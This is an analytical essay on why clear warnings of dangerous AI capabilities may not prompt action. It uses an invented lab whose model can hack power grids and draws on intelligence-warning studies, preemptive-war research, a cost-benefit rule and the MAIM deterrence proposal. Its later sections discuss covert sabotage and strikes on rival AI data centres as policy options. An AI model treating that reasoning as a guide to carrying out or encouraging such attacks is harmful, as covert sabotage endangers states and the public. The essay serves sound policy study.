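# Why a clear warning of a dangerous AI development might still not lead anyone to act

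## What a warning is and what it means to act first

Governments, armed forces and companies have often received good evidence of a coming danger and then done little about it. Scholars of conflict prevention call this failure to act on an understood warning the warning-response gap. The problem now extends to artificial intelligence (AI). The companies that build the most capable models (AI companies, or labs) test them for dangerous abilities before release, and governments watch one another's AI projects for signs of a lead. Either may learn that something dangerous is close. Whoever responds first bears burdens that those who wait do not, so it is tempting to let someone else act first.

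An invented case helps separate the parts of the problem. Larkfield, an AI company, is six weeks from releasing a new model when its testers find that the model can break into the control systems of electricity networks with almost no human help. The chief executive has them repeat the test, gets the same result and tells the government. The same month, an intelligence agency tells ministers that a state-backed laboratory in a rival country is perhaps four months from a model with the same ability. Larkfield now has to decide what to do about its own model, and the government has to decide what to do about both Larkfield and the rival.

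Action can stop at four points along this path. First, nobody may detect the danger, because the testers never try the model on industrial systems or the agency has no source in the laboratory. Second, the people warned may not believe it. The chief executive may think the test was artificial, and ministers may remember an earlier report on the same laboratory that came to nothing. Third, everyone may believe the warning without anyone deciding what to do. Larkfield waits for a rule that binds its competitors too, the government expects Larkfield to hold the model back unasked, and the foreign ministry wants to sound out allies before anyone acts. Fourth, someone may give an order that has no effect, perhaps because a business customer already has an early copy of the model and keeps using it.

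A clear warning is one whose recipient accepts that the danger is real and knows roughly what it is and how soon it could come. Larkfield's chief executive has one once the second test comes back. Most real warnings leave room for interpretation, as *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* points out, but the clear case is still instructive because it separates failing to believe a warning from failing to act on it. If people acted on every warning they believed, better tests and better spies would solve most of the problem. Otherwise, the obstacle is in the decision to act.

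### From evidence to warning

A warning is information, received by someone able to act, that a specified harm is likely unless something changes. A test result that stays in a company database is not yet a warning. Proctor (2024), in *The Warning Renaissance*, a study of warning in American intelligence, stresses that the recipient must know that the information is a warning and must have the authority to respond. He complains that many warnings are delivered inside slides and routine reports whose writers hope the reader will recognize them. Larkfield's testers could do the same by leaving their finding in an appendix.

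People disagree about how far it is a warner's job to convince as well as inform. Henry Kissinger is reported to have said, "You warned me, but you did not convince me." Proctor counts persuasion as part of the job. According to Proctor's 2025 review of *Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases*, a 2024 collection of sixteen case studies, its Norwegian editors, Bjørn Grønning and Stig Stenslie, imply that an intelligence service's duty to persuade has limits. If convincing is wholly the warner's job, every disbelieved warning is the warner's failure, and a leader who would rather not act can avoid blame by staying unconvinced.

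### Failing to detect and failing to act

Grønning and Stenslie sort failures into two types, which they call Type A and Type B. In a Type A failure, the intelligence service does not detect the threat or does not communicate a warning of it. In a Type B failure, policymakers receive the warning but do not act on it. Paul Stares said in a master class for the Council on Foreign Relations that those who study the subject usually make this distinction, between failures of intelligence and failures of policy response.

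A Type A failure can happen even when there is evidence of the danger. *Born to Warn*, an essay by Grønning and Stenslie for the intelligence studies centre at King's College London (KCSI), describes the Hamas attack on Israel of 7 October 2023. Israeli services had collected reports of fighters rehearsing assaults on replicas of Israeli installations. By one account, senior officers set such reports aside because they assumed that Hamas would avoid anything likely to provoke a counterattack, and the head of military intelligence later said that his service had failed to warn. The essay also gives a clearer example of a warning that reached leaders. At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, American leaders distrusted their intelligence agencies and ignored their reports of the virus spreading in and beyond China. *When Warning Loses to Permission*, a 2026 Just Security commentary, makes a similar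 point about the American conflict with Iran. It argues that "intelligence failure" is the wrong label for what followed, because the agencies had assessed Iran's capabilities and warned of the regional risks.

Type B is too broad for this question because it covers disbelief, indecision and botched execution. *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails* (2026), written by a former American intelligence officer for The Cipher Brief, makes finer distinctions. The intelligence producer's job ends with the warning, the policymaker's begins with a decision and the implementer's begins at execution. No office owns the work between the warning and the decision. James Wirtz, a political scientist writing for Centrum Balticum, describes this gap before Pearl Harbor. Officials in Washington and on Oahu had the assessments, but each seemed to think that someone else understood the whole picture and would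 respond. Giving one named person responsibility might fix that organisational failure, but it would not fix the failure of incentives that the former officer also describes. A policymaker who acts on a warning that proves wrong faces visible, personal consequences, while the consequences of ignoring a correct one are spread across the institution. The officer's article is an opinion piece drawn from one career, so it shows that this mechanism is plausible, but not that it is common.

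Not every case of inaction should count as a failure. Grønning and Stenslie accept that a conscious and informed decision not to mobilise countermeasures is a sufficient response to a warning. Proctor takes a similar view in *The Warning Renaissance*, where the minimum for success is that the warning prompts "a distinct decision point", whatever the decision. Suppose that Larkfield's chief executive weighs the evidence, adds safeguards and releases the model on schedule. The warning has succeeded, even if the choice is a terrible one. However, outsiders can distinguish a considered choice to wait from a drift into waiting only through records of what people said and weighed at the time.

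### Success by degrees

In *Beyond the Binary* (2025), Nikki Ikani of Leiden University objects to sorting warnings into successes and failures. Ikani instead grades them on three dimensions: analytical (whether analysts understood the threat accurately and in time), process (whether the warning reached the right people) and political (whether those people took it seriously and considered what to do). Each dimension gets one of five grades: full success, near success, moderate success or failure, significant failure, or complete failure.

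The extra detail lets Ikani show where each of her three cases went wrong. Before Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, European Union staff had flagged the peninsula as a possible target, and the Polish and Swedish foreign ministers had warned their colleagues repeatedly. Ikani grades the analysis as moderate and the process as a near success. She calls the politics a significant failure, because other governments dismissed the two ministers as hawks and several had energy ties with Russia to protect. In the case of Russian interference in the 2016 American election, American agencies knew by 2015 who was inside the Democratic National Committee's network, which Ikani grades as a full success. But when an FBI agent telephoned the committee that September, the operator put him through to a help desk, and full cooperation took another nine months, which she grades as a significant failure. Once the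 White House had the warning, officials debated options without really choosing any, which she grades as moderate. In Britain before COVID-19, every dimension failed, beginning with the analysis. The government's 2018 risk assessment gave pandemic influenza the highest impact rating, five out of five, but gave newly emerging infectious diseases only three.

The scheme is a sorting tool based on three illustrative cases, and the grades are her judgements. It is still useful for AI, because a company that runs excellent tests but obliges no one to read the results needs a different remedy from one whose directors read the results and ignore them.

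Analysts also disagree about what counts as failure. Ikani treats the American warnings before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 as a full success, at least for Washington, because the Biden administration received them, accepted them and had time to consider its options. On this view, the warnings succeeded even though the invasion went ahead. Grønning and Stenslie agree, because leaders responded with the measures they found available and appropriate. The former officer in The Cipher Brief calls the same episode a leading example of failure, because the heaviest sanctions and most of the lethal aid came only after Russian troops had crossed the border. Ikani (2026), in *Heed the warning*, assesses the NATO alliance instead, and finds that its decisive shortfall was that member states never reconciled their differing views of the threat. These analysts agree on what happened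 but differ over whether a response has to match the danger or merely exist, and over whose response counts. A government that responded to the news of the rival laboratory with a diplomatic protest would succeed if any response is enough, but fail if the response has to match the danger.

A false alarm is a warning of a danger that was not real, or not as described. A warning that leads people to avert a real threat can look like a false alarm, because the threat never appears. Grønning and Stenslie observe that the resulting damage to reputation can make intelligence services more timid and leaders less responsive the next time. Real false alarms can do far more harm. Grønning and Stenslie's example is the American intelligence on Iraqi weapons of mass destruction, which preceded an invasion and a war that killed hundreds of thousands of people. If Larkfield shelves its model and no power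 station ever goes dark, its critics will easily be able to argue that there was nothing to fear.

### Preemption and prevention

When the danger comes from a rival, the terms for acting first come from the study of war. In *Preventive War*, the political scientist Jack Levy distinguishes two motives for striking first that people confuse in everyday speech. Preemption is a response to an attack that the striker believes is imminent. The striker does not want a war but thinks it has no choice, and it seeks the advantage of hitting first. Prevention is a response to a rival's growing strength when no attack is imminent. The striker wants a war soon rather than risk fighting one later under worse conditions. The political scientist Dan Reiter counted the cases and found that preemptive wars are rare.

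Levy uses "preventive war" only for military force, and treats covert action, arms programmes and alliances as other ways to achieve the same end. In the broader sense, prevention means acting now to stop a rival from becoming more dangerous later, which also includes sanctions and sabotage.

Most of what a state could do to a foreign AI project would be prevention in this broader sense. The laboratory in the example is about to finish a model. Nobody has evidence that its government has decided to black out a foreign city, and even with the model finished, someone would still have to choose a target and order the attack. The warned government mainly fears facing a stronger rival with more leverage in every later dispute. Levy notes that even a limited shift in power can provoke a strike if it takes the rival past an important threshold, nuclear weapons being the clearest example, and he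 lists technological breakthroughs among the sudden jumps that can prompt this reasoning. He does not discuss AI, so applying his argument to it is an inference, which is strongest if dangerous abilities arrive in jumps.

The line between preventive and preemptive strikes can blur. Intelligence that the rival meant to use its model against the power grid next week would make a strike preemptive. A government might also regard the finishing date as the attack if it expected the first country to finish to gain an unanswerable advantage overnight. In other cases, a government striking preventively must ask its allies and public to accept two forecasts, one about what the rival will be able to do and one about what it will then choose to do, while a government striking preemptively can at least point to an attack in preparation.

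### What acting first can consist of

Acting first means taking a step that requires real sacrifice to address a danger, before the harm occurs and before others have taken a similar step. A statement of concern does not qualify because it requires almost no sacrifice, and neither does pausing after every competitor has paused. Acting first need not involve striking a rival. Larkfield would be acting first if it withheld its model while others kept selling theirs, but this would be neither preemption nor prevention, since the danger lies in its own product.

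| Who acts | Step | What it would mean in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Report | Larkfield tells the government and other labs what its tests found |
| Company | Withhold | Larkfield keeps the finished model off the market |
| Company | Pause | Larkfield stops developing stronger models until it has safeguards |
| State | Restrain its own firms | The government forbids Larkfield and its domestic competitors to release such models |
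| State | Sanction | The government cuts the rival laboratory off from chips, money or customers |
| State | Sabotage | The government secretly disrupts the laboratory's work |
| State | Attack | The government uses open military force against the laboratory |
| Coalition | Joint limits | Several states hold their own companies to a common ceiling |
| Coalition | Joint pressure | Several states penalise the rival together |

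These steps differ greatly in cost and in how easily they can be reversed. A company can later release something it withheld, but nobody can undo an air strike. Some actors may well take the steps near the top of a group readily and almost never take those near the bottom, so saying that people "fail to act" on warnings means little without specifying which action.

There are four competing views of what happens after a clear warning arrives. The first is that actors who believe the danger is real will still hold back, because moving first would damage their reputation, alliances and legitimacy. The second is that fear of a rival will outweigh these concerns, so the greater risk is a rush to sabotage or attack. The third is that few warnings will lead recipients to consider moving first, because they will doubt the warnings or treat them as a reason to speed up their own work. The fourth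 is that waiting is often right, since warnings can be mistaken and early action can do serious harm.

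## The view that the costs of moving first hold actors back

Suppose Larkfield's chief executive fully believes the test results. If the company withheld the model, it would still lose sales from the first week, and customers could go to a competitor. In return, it would reduce the chance of a blackout in cities where it may own nothing, and another lab might release a model with the same ability a few months later anyway.

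On this view, a leader can fully accept a warning, weigh it honestly and still wait, without being timid or badly informed. Acting has certain and immediate disadvantages for the actor, while the benefit is uncertain, goes mostly to other people and is hard to see, because a successful action prevents the harm from ever happening.

Writers on war have argued that striking first brings certain harm and that its benefit is hard to prove. In his essay *Striking First* (2003), Richard Betts argues that a government that starts a war is certain to suffer for it, while the enemy might never have attacked, so the burden of proof is on whoever wants to strike. *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a University of Maryland report for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, warns that doubters will always question whether a first strike was necessary, because removing a threat may also remove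 the proof that it existed. It predicts that the world's gratitude for this kind of leadership will be "muted and incomplete".

A government cannot count on the strike working, either. Reiter (2006), in *Preventive War and Its Alternatives*, examined past attempts to slow the spread of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and found that preventive attacks generally failed to delay it. Lindley and Schildkraut looked at 79 large wars between states from 1815 to 1991 and found that the side that started the war won 55 percent of them, but only 33 percent of the 23 wars since 1945. These figures include wars of conquest, so they are evidence that leaders overrate their chances in general, but only weak evidence about preventive attacks.

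### How often states strike first

If moving first has such serious drawbacks, states should seldom do it even when they expect an attack. Dan Reiter tested a version of that claim in a 1995 article, *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth*. He searched the wars between states since 1815 for those that one side began because it thought the other was about to attack, and found three: the First World War, China's attack on United Nations forces in Korea, and Israel's 1967 war.

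RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study by Karl Mueller and four colleagues for the US Air Force, summarises Reiter's explanation that leaders know a crisis can tempt both sides to shoot first, so they use diplomacy to keep out of wars they would rather not fight. It also reports two objections. Some scholars would remove the First World War from the list of three preemptive wars because they think the great powers were mainly keeping their commitments to allies. Stephen Van Evera, a political scientist, thinks there are more than three cases, and adds that the few preemptive wars were devastating and could well happen again.

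Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, counted a broader category and found a much larger share. His best estimate is that 29 percent of the 79 major wars between states from 1816 to 1997 were preemptive, preventive or both. He combined existing databases that record which side attacked first and which states wanted to overturn the existing order ("revisionist" states), rather than judging the motives behind each war himself. When a state content with the existing order attacked a revisionist one, he assumed that fear was the reason. Fifteen wars (19 percent) fit that description. In eleven others, both sides were revisionist or both were content, so they can't be clearly classified this way. Counting all eleven would bring the total to 33 percent.

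To estimate how many of the eleven doubtful wars began from fear, Lindley compared the attackers' strength. In the fifteen clear cases, the attacker had on average 45 percent of the two sides' combined power, while revisionists that attacked contented states had 70 percent. Adding the eleven doubtful wars to the fifteen raised the average only to 48 percent, about what we would expect if eight of the eleven also began from fear. Counting those eight gives 23 of 79 wars, or 29 percent.

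I would not lean hard on that last step.

The rule assumes that frightened states attack when they are weak and ambitious ones when they are strong. That is plausible, but Lindley also uses the same power figures to check his coding. The rule also produces some odd results, such as counting the Vietnam War as preemptive or preventive because the United States made the first large attack and North Vietnam was the revisionist. Lindley didn't recode such cases by hand because that would have invited the suspicion that he was choosing his answer.

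The two counts conflict less than they seem to. The databases don't record how soon either side expected an attack, so Lindley cannot separate preemption from prevention. Reiter's three wars would be about 4 percent of Lindley's 79, and most of the others are probably cases of prevention, which both RAND and Betts consider far more common. *Historical Trends on Preemption* disputes that such wars are rare. It argues that people forget them because nobody wants to admit that dictators feel genuine fear or that democracies plan to start wars.

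Preventive wars are more common than preemptive ones, even though they are harder to justify and so should carry a heavier political cost. That seems to count against the view that costs hold leaders back, but leaders also have far more opportunities for preventive war. Almost any rising rival offers one, whereas an enemy visibly about to attack is unusual. Testing the view requires knowing how often leaders who had a warning, believed it and could have struck decided against it. Neither Reiter's count nor Lindley's includes those decisions, because both begin from wars that took place.

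The rarity of preemptive war also has explanations other than reputation, allies or legitimacy. RAND notes that aggressors usually hide their preparations, so the victim never gets the chance to preempt, and that states avoid posing obvious threats to anyone who could eliminate those threats by striking first. *Preemptive War*, a short teaching page from Game Theory 101, adds that war destroys things both sides value, so there is normally some bargain that each would prefer to fighting. The advantage of striking first rules out every such bargain only when it exceeds the losses from war, which it seldom does. On that account, the destruction itself restrains leaders, and they might strike far more readily if the action involved little loss and no bloodshed, as some forms of sabotage do.

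### What leaders weigh

RAND's study is more useful for explaining why states strike first than for estimating how often they do. In its account, the decision depends on how certain the enemy's attack is and how much better off the state would be striking first than being struck first. Both were high for Israel in 1967, which made the choice comparatively easy. Far more often, both are low, and leaders turn to deterrence without seriously considering an attack.

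The decision is hard when a state has only one of the two main reasons to strike first. It may be fairly sure that an attack is coming but gain little from going first, so even a slim chance of avoiding war can make waiting look better. Or it may gain a great deal from going first but be unsure that the attack will ever come. Most decisions about a rival's AI project would be of this second kind. RAND notes that if the chance of an enemy attack is only 50-50, striking is as likely to make things worse as better, because the alternative may be peace.

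RAND suggests that leaders first ask whether a strike would bring a military advantage, since one that wouldn't is rarely worth discussing, and then weigh that advantage against the political consequences. Those consequences can outweigh the advantage, as they did when Israel chose not to preempt in October 1973. Leaders' own moral views also affect the decision. Revulsion at striking first was a leading reason the Truman and Eisenhower administrations rejected preventive war against the Soviet Union, and opponents of such a war mentioned it more than the likely death toll.

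These considerations do not always favour waiting. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Kennedy administration expected heavy losses in the coming midterm elections if it looked soft on the Soviets. RAND's evidence comes from twelve cases, and the state attacked in eight of them. RAND chose the cases for their relevance to American policy and warns against calculating rates from them. The possible attacker was the United States or Israel in all but one, so the cases provide little evidence about how an authoritarian government would weigh the same considerations, and no direct evidence about companies.

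### Reputation

An actor that moves first risks being wrong in public, as the United States was when it led the invasion of Iraq in 2003. RAND judged that after the expected weapons of mass destruction failed to turn up, intelligence assessments of such weapons and politicians who called for attacks would have far less credibility, and that another such operation would struggle to find support at home or abroad.

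Acting early may also bring little reward, even if the warning proves right. The best evidence on this comes from elections. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared American spending on natural disasters with votes for president. Voters rewarded the president's party for delivering relief after a disaster, but not for spending on preparedness beforehand, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevented about fifteen dollars of future damage. A politician who cares about votes therefore has reason to wait for a disaster and spend on relief.

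That finding shows that voters give little credit for prevention, but not that they punish it, and a flood barrier angers fewer people than a sanction or an air strike. The evidence for punishment is mostly historical. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow, whose work RAND cites, argues that German leaders had good strategic reasons to attack Russia well before 1914, but that domestic pressures and worries about their international reputation made it difficult. They did eventually go to war, so worries about reputation may have only delayed the decision.

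It is hard to say whether moving first would hurt or help a company. Investors might see Larkfield's decision to withhold the model as timid, especially if a competitor released something similar and no harm followed, but electricity firms and governments might trust Larkfield more.

### Allies

Partners can make a first move more difficult by refusing to help with it. According to RAND, a state that attacks first, even for defensive reasons, can gain a reputation for recklessness that makes alliances harder to form. In the worst case, other states unite against it or attack it preventively. Many governments would therefore rather suffer the first attack than launch it.

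Losing the cooperation of allies can have practical consequences. Because allies are less likely to support a preventive attack, RAND advises planners to favour aircraft that can fly from very long range or from the sea, without foreign bases or permission to cross foreign airspace. A state without such forces may be unable to act alone. The same problem arises with milder steps. If Larkfield's government cuts the rival laboratory off from chips, a supplier in an allied country that was never persuaded can fill the order, and the government will have offended its ally without keeping chips from the laboratory.

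How much opposition an actor faces for moving first depends partly on its conduct. According to *Historical Trends on Preemption*, other states sometimes side with a power that strikes first and sometimes unite against it. The paper predicts that they will be more tolerant of a country that serves a general good and restrains itself afterwards, and suggests that how leaders address their allies also matters somewhat. Consultation can reduce opposition, but it takes time and gives more people the chance to leak the plan or object to it.

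Governments also differ in how much they care about allies' objections, which can hold back only leaders who mind them. RAND wrote that the Bush administration had made clear it worried less about diplomatic fallout than its recent predecessors had.

### Legitimacy

Preventive attacks are harder to justify under international law than preemptive ones. According to RAND, a state may use force in self-defence or with the authorisation of the United Nations Security Council, which is very unlikely to approve a first strike. Striking first in self-defence traditionally requires certain or nearly certain knowledge that an attack is imminent. Some legal scholars would also allow a strike when the last chance to stop a threat is about to pass, but that proposal was not widely accepted when RAND wrote.

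According to RAND, most legal scholars hold that the severity of a possible harm does not affect whether a state may legally strike first to prevent it. On this view, a government that feared a catastrophe from a rival's AI model would have no stronger legal case for attacking than one that feared a minor harm, even though it would have a stronger motive. Officials may also face personal risk, since the International Criminal Court could in principle try those who planned or ordered an illegal attack.

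Betts doubts that international law restrains governments from going to war. He knows of no case in which a government thought war strategically necessary but held back because international law forbade it. In his view, leaders decide what they think is right and then find a lawyer to defend it. He thinks domestic law is different because Congress can remove a president who breaks it.

RAND's position is more compatible with this than it first appears. RAND accepts that illegality alone may not stop the United States, but argues that if other countries believe an attack is illegal, they will see it as less legitimate, which affects whether they help or hinder it. Law would then discourage an attack by worsening its consequences, without ruling it out. This seems more defensible than the claim that law alone prevents attacks, but it is harder to test, because a leader deterred by those consequences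 can always give another reason for waiting.

*Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (2013), by the political scientists Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks, used survey experiments in Britain and the United States to test public support for preventive strikes. Respondents read about a country that was developing nuclear weapons and were asked whether their own government should attack its nuclear sites. The country was described at random as either a democracy or not a democracy. Support for a strike was more than ten percentage points lower when the target was a democracy. The difference came mainly from how threatening respondents found the country and how immoral they thought the strike would be, and much less from the expected cost or chance of failure.

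So the public does weigh legitimacy, but how much depends on the target. A government that wanted to attack an authoritarian rival's laboratory would probably meet less resistance at home than one that wanted to attack a democracy's. Military Strategy Magazine gives an example consistent with this. In September 2015 Hillary Clinton said that as president she would not hesitate to use force if Iran tried to obtain a nuclear weapon. The press covered the remark widely, but most other political leaders said nothing about it. A candidate's threat is a much smaller step than an attack, though, and those leaders might have objected once bombing began.

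### When the sums favour waiting

A simple rule brings these considerations together. An actor moves first when

p × r × L × (1 − q) > K

- p is the chance that the danger is real.
- r is the share of the loss that acting would avert.
- L is the loss, as the actor counts it.
- q is the chance that someone else will act equally well.
- K is the cost of acting first, including the costs to reputation, alliances and legitimacy.

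The left side is the benefit the actor expects from acting. As an illustration, let L be 100, and suppose that acting would avert 30 percent of the loss (r = 0.3) and that there is a 30 percent chance someone else will step in (q = 0.3). An actor who is certain that the danger is real expects a benefit of 1 × 0.3 × 100 × 0.7 = 21, and so waits if acting costs 25.

| Situation | p | q | K | Expected benefit | Result |
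|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain danger, high cost | 1.0 | 0.3 | 25 | 21.0 | Waits |
| Probable danger, lower cost | 0.8 | 0.3 | 15 | 16.8 | Acts |
| Less probable danger, lower cost | 0.7 | 0.3 | 15 | 14.7 | Waits |
| Probable danger, nobody else will act | 0.9 | 0.0 | 25 | 27.0 | Acts |

Rearranging the rule shows that an actor will move only if its confidence, p, exceeds K ÷ (r × L × (1 − q)). That threshold is about 0.71 when the cost is 15 and about 1.19 when it is 25. Since no probability can exceed 1, no warning could lead the actor to move in the second case, even with more testing or better spying. The actor would need a less costly or more effective step, or a reason to believe that nobody else was going to take one.

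An actor's L includes only the losses that matter to it. Suppose the blackout would cause society a loss of 1,000, but Larkfield counts only 100 because it would suffer or be held responsible for only part of the damage. Acting costs 25, and its expected benefit is 210 for society but only 21 for Larkfield. Making the company liable for the damage would narrow the gap by raising its L.

Actors may also hold back because they expect someone else to act. When Larkfield and the government wait for each other, each makes it less likely that the other will get the action it is counting on. Both could be behaving sensibly given their own estimates, while overestimating the chance that the other will act.

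The rule treats K as fixed, although an actor that turns out to have been wrong will usually suffer more than one whose warning proves correct. It also has no separate term for the blame that follows inaction, which the Kennedy administration evidently feared. If that blame is large enough, waiting can do more political damage than acting, and this view then predicts that actors will rush to move.

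### Evidence that others can see

In the argument so far, better evidence affects only p, the actor's own belief. But RAND observes that the political costs of striking first are greatest when the threat does not look dire to outsiders. If an actor can show its evidence to allies, courts and the public, that evidence may lower the cost K as well as raise p.

Whether an actor can publish its evidence can matter more than how good the evidence is. Suppose that an actor with a cost of 25 receives a secret report that raises p from 0.6 to 0.95. In the example above, its expected benefit rises from 12.6 to just under 20, and it still waits. Now suppose that it instead receives weaker evidence that raises p only to 0.8, but that it can publish this evidence and doing so lowers the cost to 15. The expected benefit is 16.8, and it acts. An observer might conclude that the actor waited in the first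 case because it doubted the report, even though it was more convinced then than in the second case.

Publishing the evidence can also discourage the actor from moving, because others who see it may act themselves, which raises q. If q goes from 0.3 to 0.4 in the published case, the expected benefit falls to 14.4, just below the cost, and the actor waits again. This does no harm if somebody else moves, but if nobody does, more people are convinced of the danger and all of them are waiting for one another.

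The evidence that would settle the question is often the hardest to show. According to RAND, analysts can seldom read an adversary's intentions from observable objects and movements, so they depend on closely held information from human sources or intercepted messages. In 1962 the United States could show the world photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba, but the photographs did not show what Moscow meant to do with them. With a rival's AI project, even the capability may be hard to show, because it could consist of files on a server.

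Larkfield has an easier task with its own model because it can let government testers, and perhaps a competitor's, repeat the test under supervision. They would see the danger without Larkfield having to publish instructions for attacking a power network. The ministers cannot do this with the rival laboratory. Their evidence may come from a person inside it, and releasing enough detail to persuade a sceptical ally could expose that person and stop further warnings.

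## The view that fear of a rival will outweigh those costs

The ministers in the example have far more control over Larkfield than over the laboratory abroad. They can forbid Larkfield to release its model, and Larkfield will still be subject to their laws next year. If the foreign laboratory finishes its model, the ministers will face a stronger foreign government that they cannot regulate, and their country will bear most of any harm.

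That changes the numbers in the rule from the previous section, under which an actor moves first when p × r × L × (1 − q) > K. Larkfield counted only a small part of the blackout's damage as its own loss. A government that fears for its country's survival counts all of it, so L is much larger. It also thinks it less likely that someone else will deal with the problem, so q is smaller. Suppose the ministers put the loss at 400 instead of 100 and see a 10 percent chance that another state will act. They think the warning has only an even chance of being right and that acting would avert 30 percent of the loss. The expected benefit is 0.5 × 0.3 × 400 × 0.9 = 54, so they would act at a cost of 25 or even 50. The actor in the earlier example waited despite being certain of the danger.

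On this view, a government that fears its rival accepts the political damage of acting first, and may act on a warning that turns out to be wrong.

### The commitment problem

The commitment problem explains how two governments with good information can fail to agree on a bargain that both would prefer to war. A state that is about to become much stronger cannot bind itself to keep today's terms once it has the power to change them. Its declining rival knows this and may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

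Suppose two states divide something worth 100 a year for two years. If they fight, each side loses 20 and the winner takes everything from then on. This year the established power would have a 70 percent chance of winning. At the end of the year its rival will finish a powerful AI model, and that chance will drop to 10 percent.

1. If the established power fights now, it expects 0.7 × 200 − 20 = 120. The rival expects 0.3 × 200 − 20 = 40.
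2. Both would do better with a deal that gave the established power 65 a year and the rival 35. Over two years they would get 130 and 70.
3. Next year, however, the rival could expect 0.9 × 100 − 20 = 70 from a war, twice what the deal gives it. The established power would expect 0.1 × 100 − 20 = −10, so it would give in to almost any demand.
4. The established power can see this coming. The most the rival can offer that will certainly stick is the whole 100 this year, which is less than the 120 from fighting now. So the established power attacks.

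The two states end up with 160 between them when they could have had 200. Even if the rival sincerely intends to keep the deal, its intentions could change along with its strength or its leaders.

The result depends on how large the shift is and how terrible the war would be. If the established power's chance of winning fell only to 50 percent, it could expect 30 from a war next year, so the rival would have to leave it at least that much. Peace could then be worth up to 130, and the two could strike a bargain. If each side lost 60 from fighting, attacking now would be worth only 80 to the established power, and it would do better to accept a generous offer.

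Promises of restraint may be especially hard to believe when they concern AI. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military uses of AI are almost impossible to tell apart. Checking that a rival had kept a promise would take inspections intrusive enough to expose its military and commercial secrets. The government in the example could therefore receive an assurance that the laboratory's model was for managing power stations, and have no good way of checking whether that was its only purpose.

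### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, built a strategy around this fear in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that if one state makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. The sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres.

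They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Under MAIM, a state holds back from a bid for dominance because it expects rivals to sabotage its project, much as a nuclear power holds back from an attack that would bring about its own ruin. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, because sabotaging a project is relatively easy.

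If this view is right, states are already deterring one another without a treaty. A warned state would rarely have to carry out its threat of sabotage, because the leading state would slow down first. But the threat has to be believable, so MAIM cannot work if states usually do nothing when they learn that a rival is about to pull ahead, however easy sabotage is.

AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a defence of MAIM, argues that fear of a rival would give governments a motive to act. It argues that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists and engineers might quickly develop weapons that gave it overwhelming battlefield advantages, and might even undermine nuclear deterrence. Governments facing that prospect would have little trouble justifying sabotage to their own people and to other states as self-preservation. They would also be able to carry it out. The largest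 data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground, and security at most labs is lax.

The claim about justification directly contradicts the view that costs hold actors back, and some of the evidence for that view supports the claim. Tomz and Weeks found that people were more willing to strike a country they thought threatening, and RAND thought that a first strike would do the least political damage if outsiders also saw the danger as dire. However, an ally that buys AI services from the accused country may see a commercial project where the frightened government sees a bid for world domination.

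### What leaders believe about AGI

Burdette and Demelash present the finding that most qualifies this view in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND working paper. They ask whether states might go to war over artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can match or exceed human performance, either to secure its advantages for themselves or to deny them to a rival. They conclude that preventive war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that states are more likely to start one to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a monopoly.

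*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, published by RAND, examines what affects the pressure on leaders to take preventive action. The pressure is greatest when they expect AGI to bring a large advantage that arrives quickly and lasts. It also rises if they think an attack would work without much harm to their own country. A government that expects to catch up within a year has much less reason to fight than one that expects to be behind for good.

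MAIM is mainly about attacks by states that are behind, but the commitment problem suggests that the state in front is the more likely attacker. The problem arises when a state expects to decline, and a state with a monopoly on AGI has a great deal to lose as others catch up. It would also know from experience what AGI could do, and might have new weapons to protect it from retaliation. A state about to fall behind would have to attack a stronger opponent based on a forecast. If this is right, the governments most in need of restraint may be those that developed AGI first.

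Leaders will have to make these judgements before anyone knows what AGI can do. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller, who led RAND's study of first strikes, argues that stability depends less on the rate of progress than on what decision-makers believe about it. Enthusiasts have predicted that AGI will provide irresistible offensive weapons, a defence against nuclear attack, explosive economic growth and the ability to manipulate a rival's political system. A government that believes these predictions may attack even if all four are wrong. Miles Brundage, another contributor, warns that a state could feel an "imperative to strike first" if it thought a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent.

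This creates a problem for anyone who wants governments to take AI seriously. Import AI, a newsletter about AI research, identified the problem in Burdette and Demelash's work. Telling policymakers how powerful AI could become might help them prepare, but it might also persuade them that they must not let a rival have it. Mueller advises the leader of the race not to oversell AGI's military potential to an insecure rival. He doubts that the American government could do much to stop the overselling, because companies seeking investment have a strong incentive to continue it.

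For a state to attack, it must be afraid and deterrence must fail, and Mueller points out that deterrence usually works. States have always had reasons to hate each other, yet wars between them are rare, and leaders seldom take risks they know are large. Desperate states are the exception, as Japan was when it started a disastrous war in 1941. Mueller finds it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in the race to AGI might feel much as Japan's leaders did. But he adds that they could instead be content to let the Americans build AGI first, then copy it and put it to better use. In that case, they would want to spy on American labs and leave them running.

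### Attacks that nobody can prove

Much of the political damage a government suffers for attacking comes from others knowing it was responsible. Allies cannot easily condemn a government for a fault in a foreign data centre if nobody can tell whether it was sabotage. Covert sabotage might therefore avoid many of the penalties that deter governments from air strikes, so it is the most likely way that fear of a rival would lead a government to attack.

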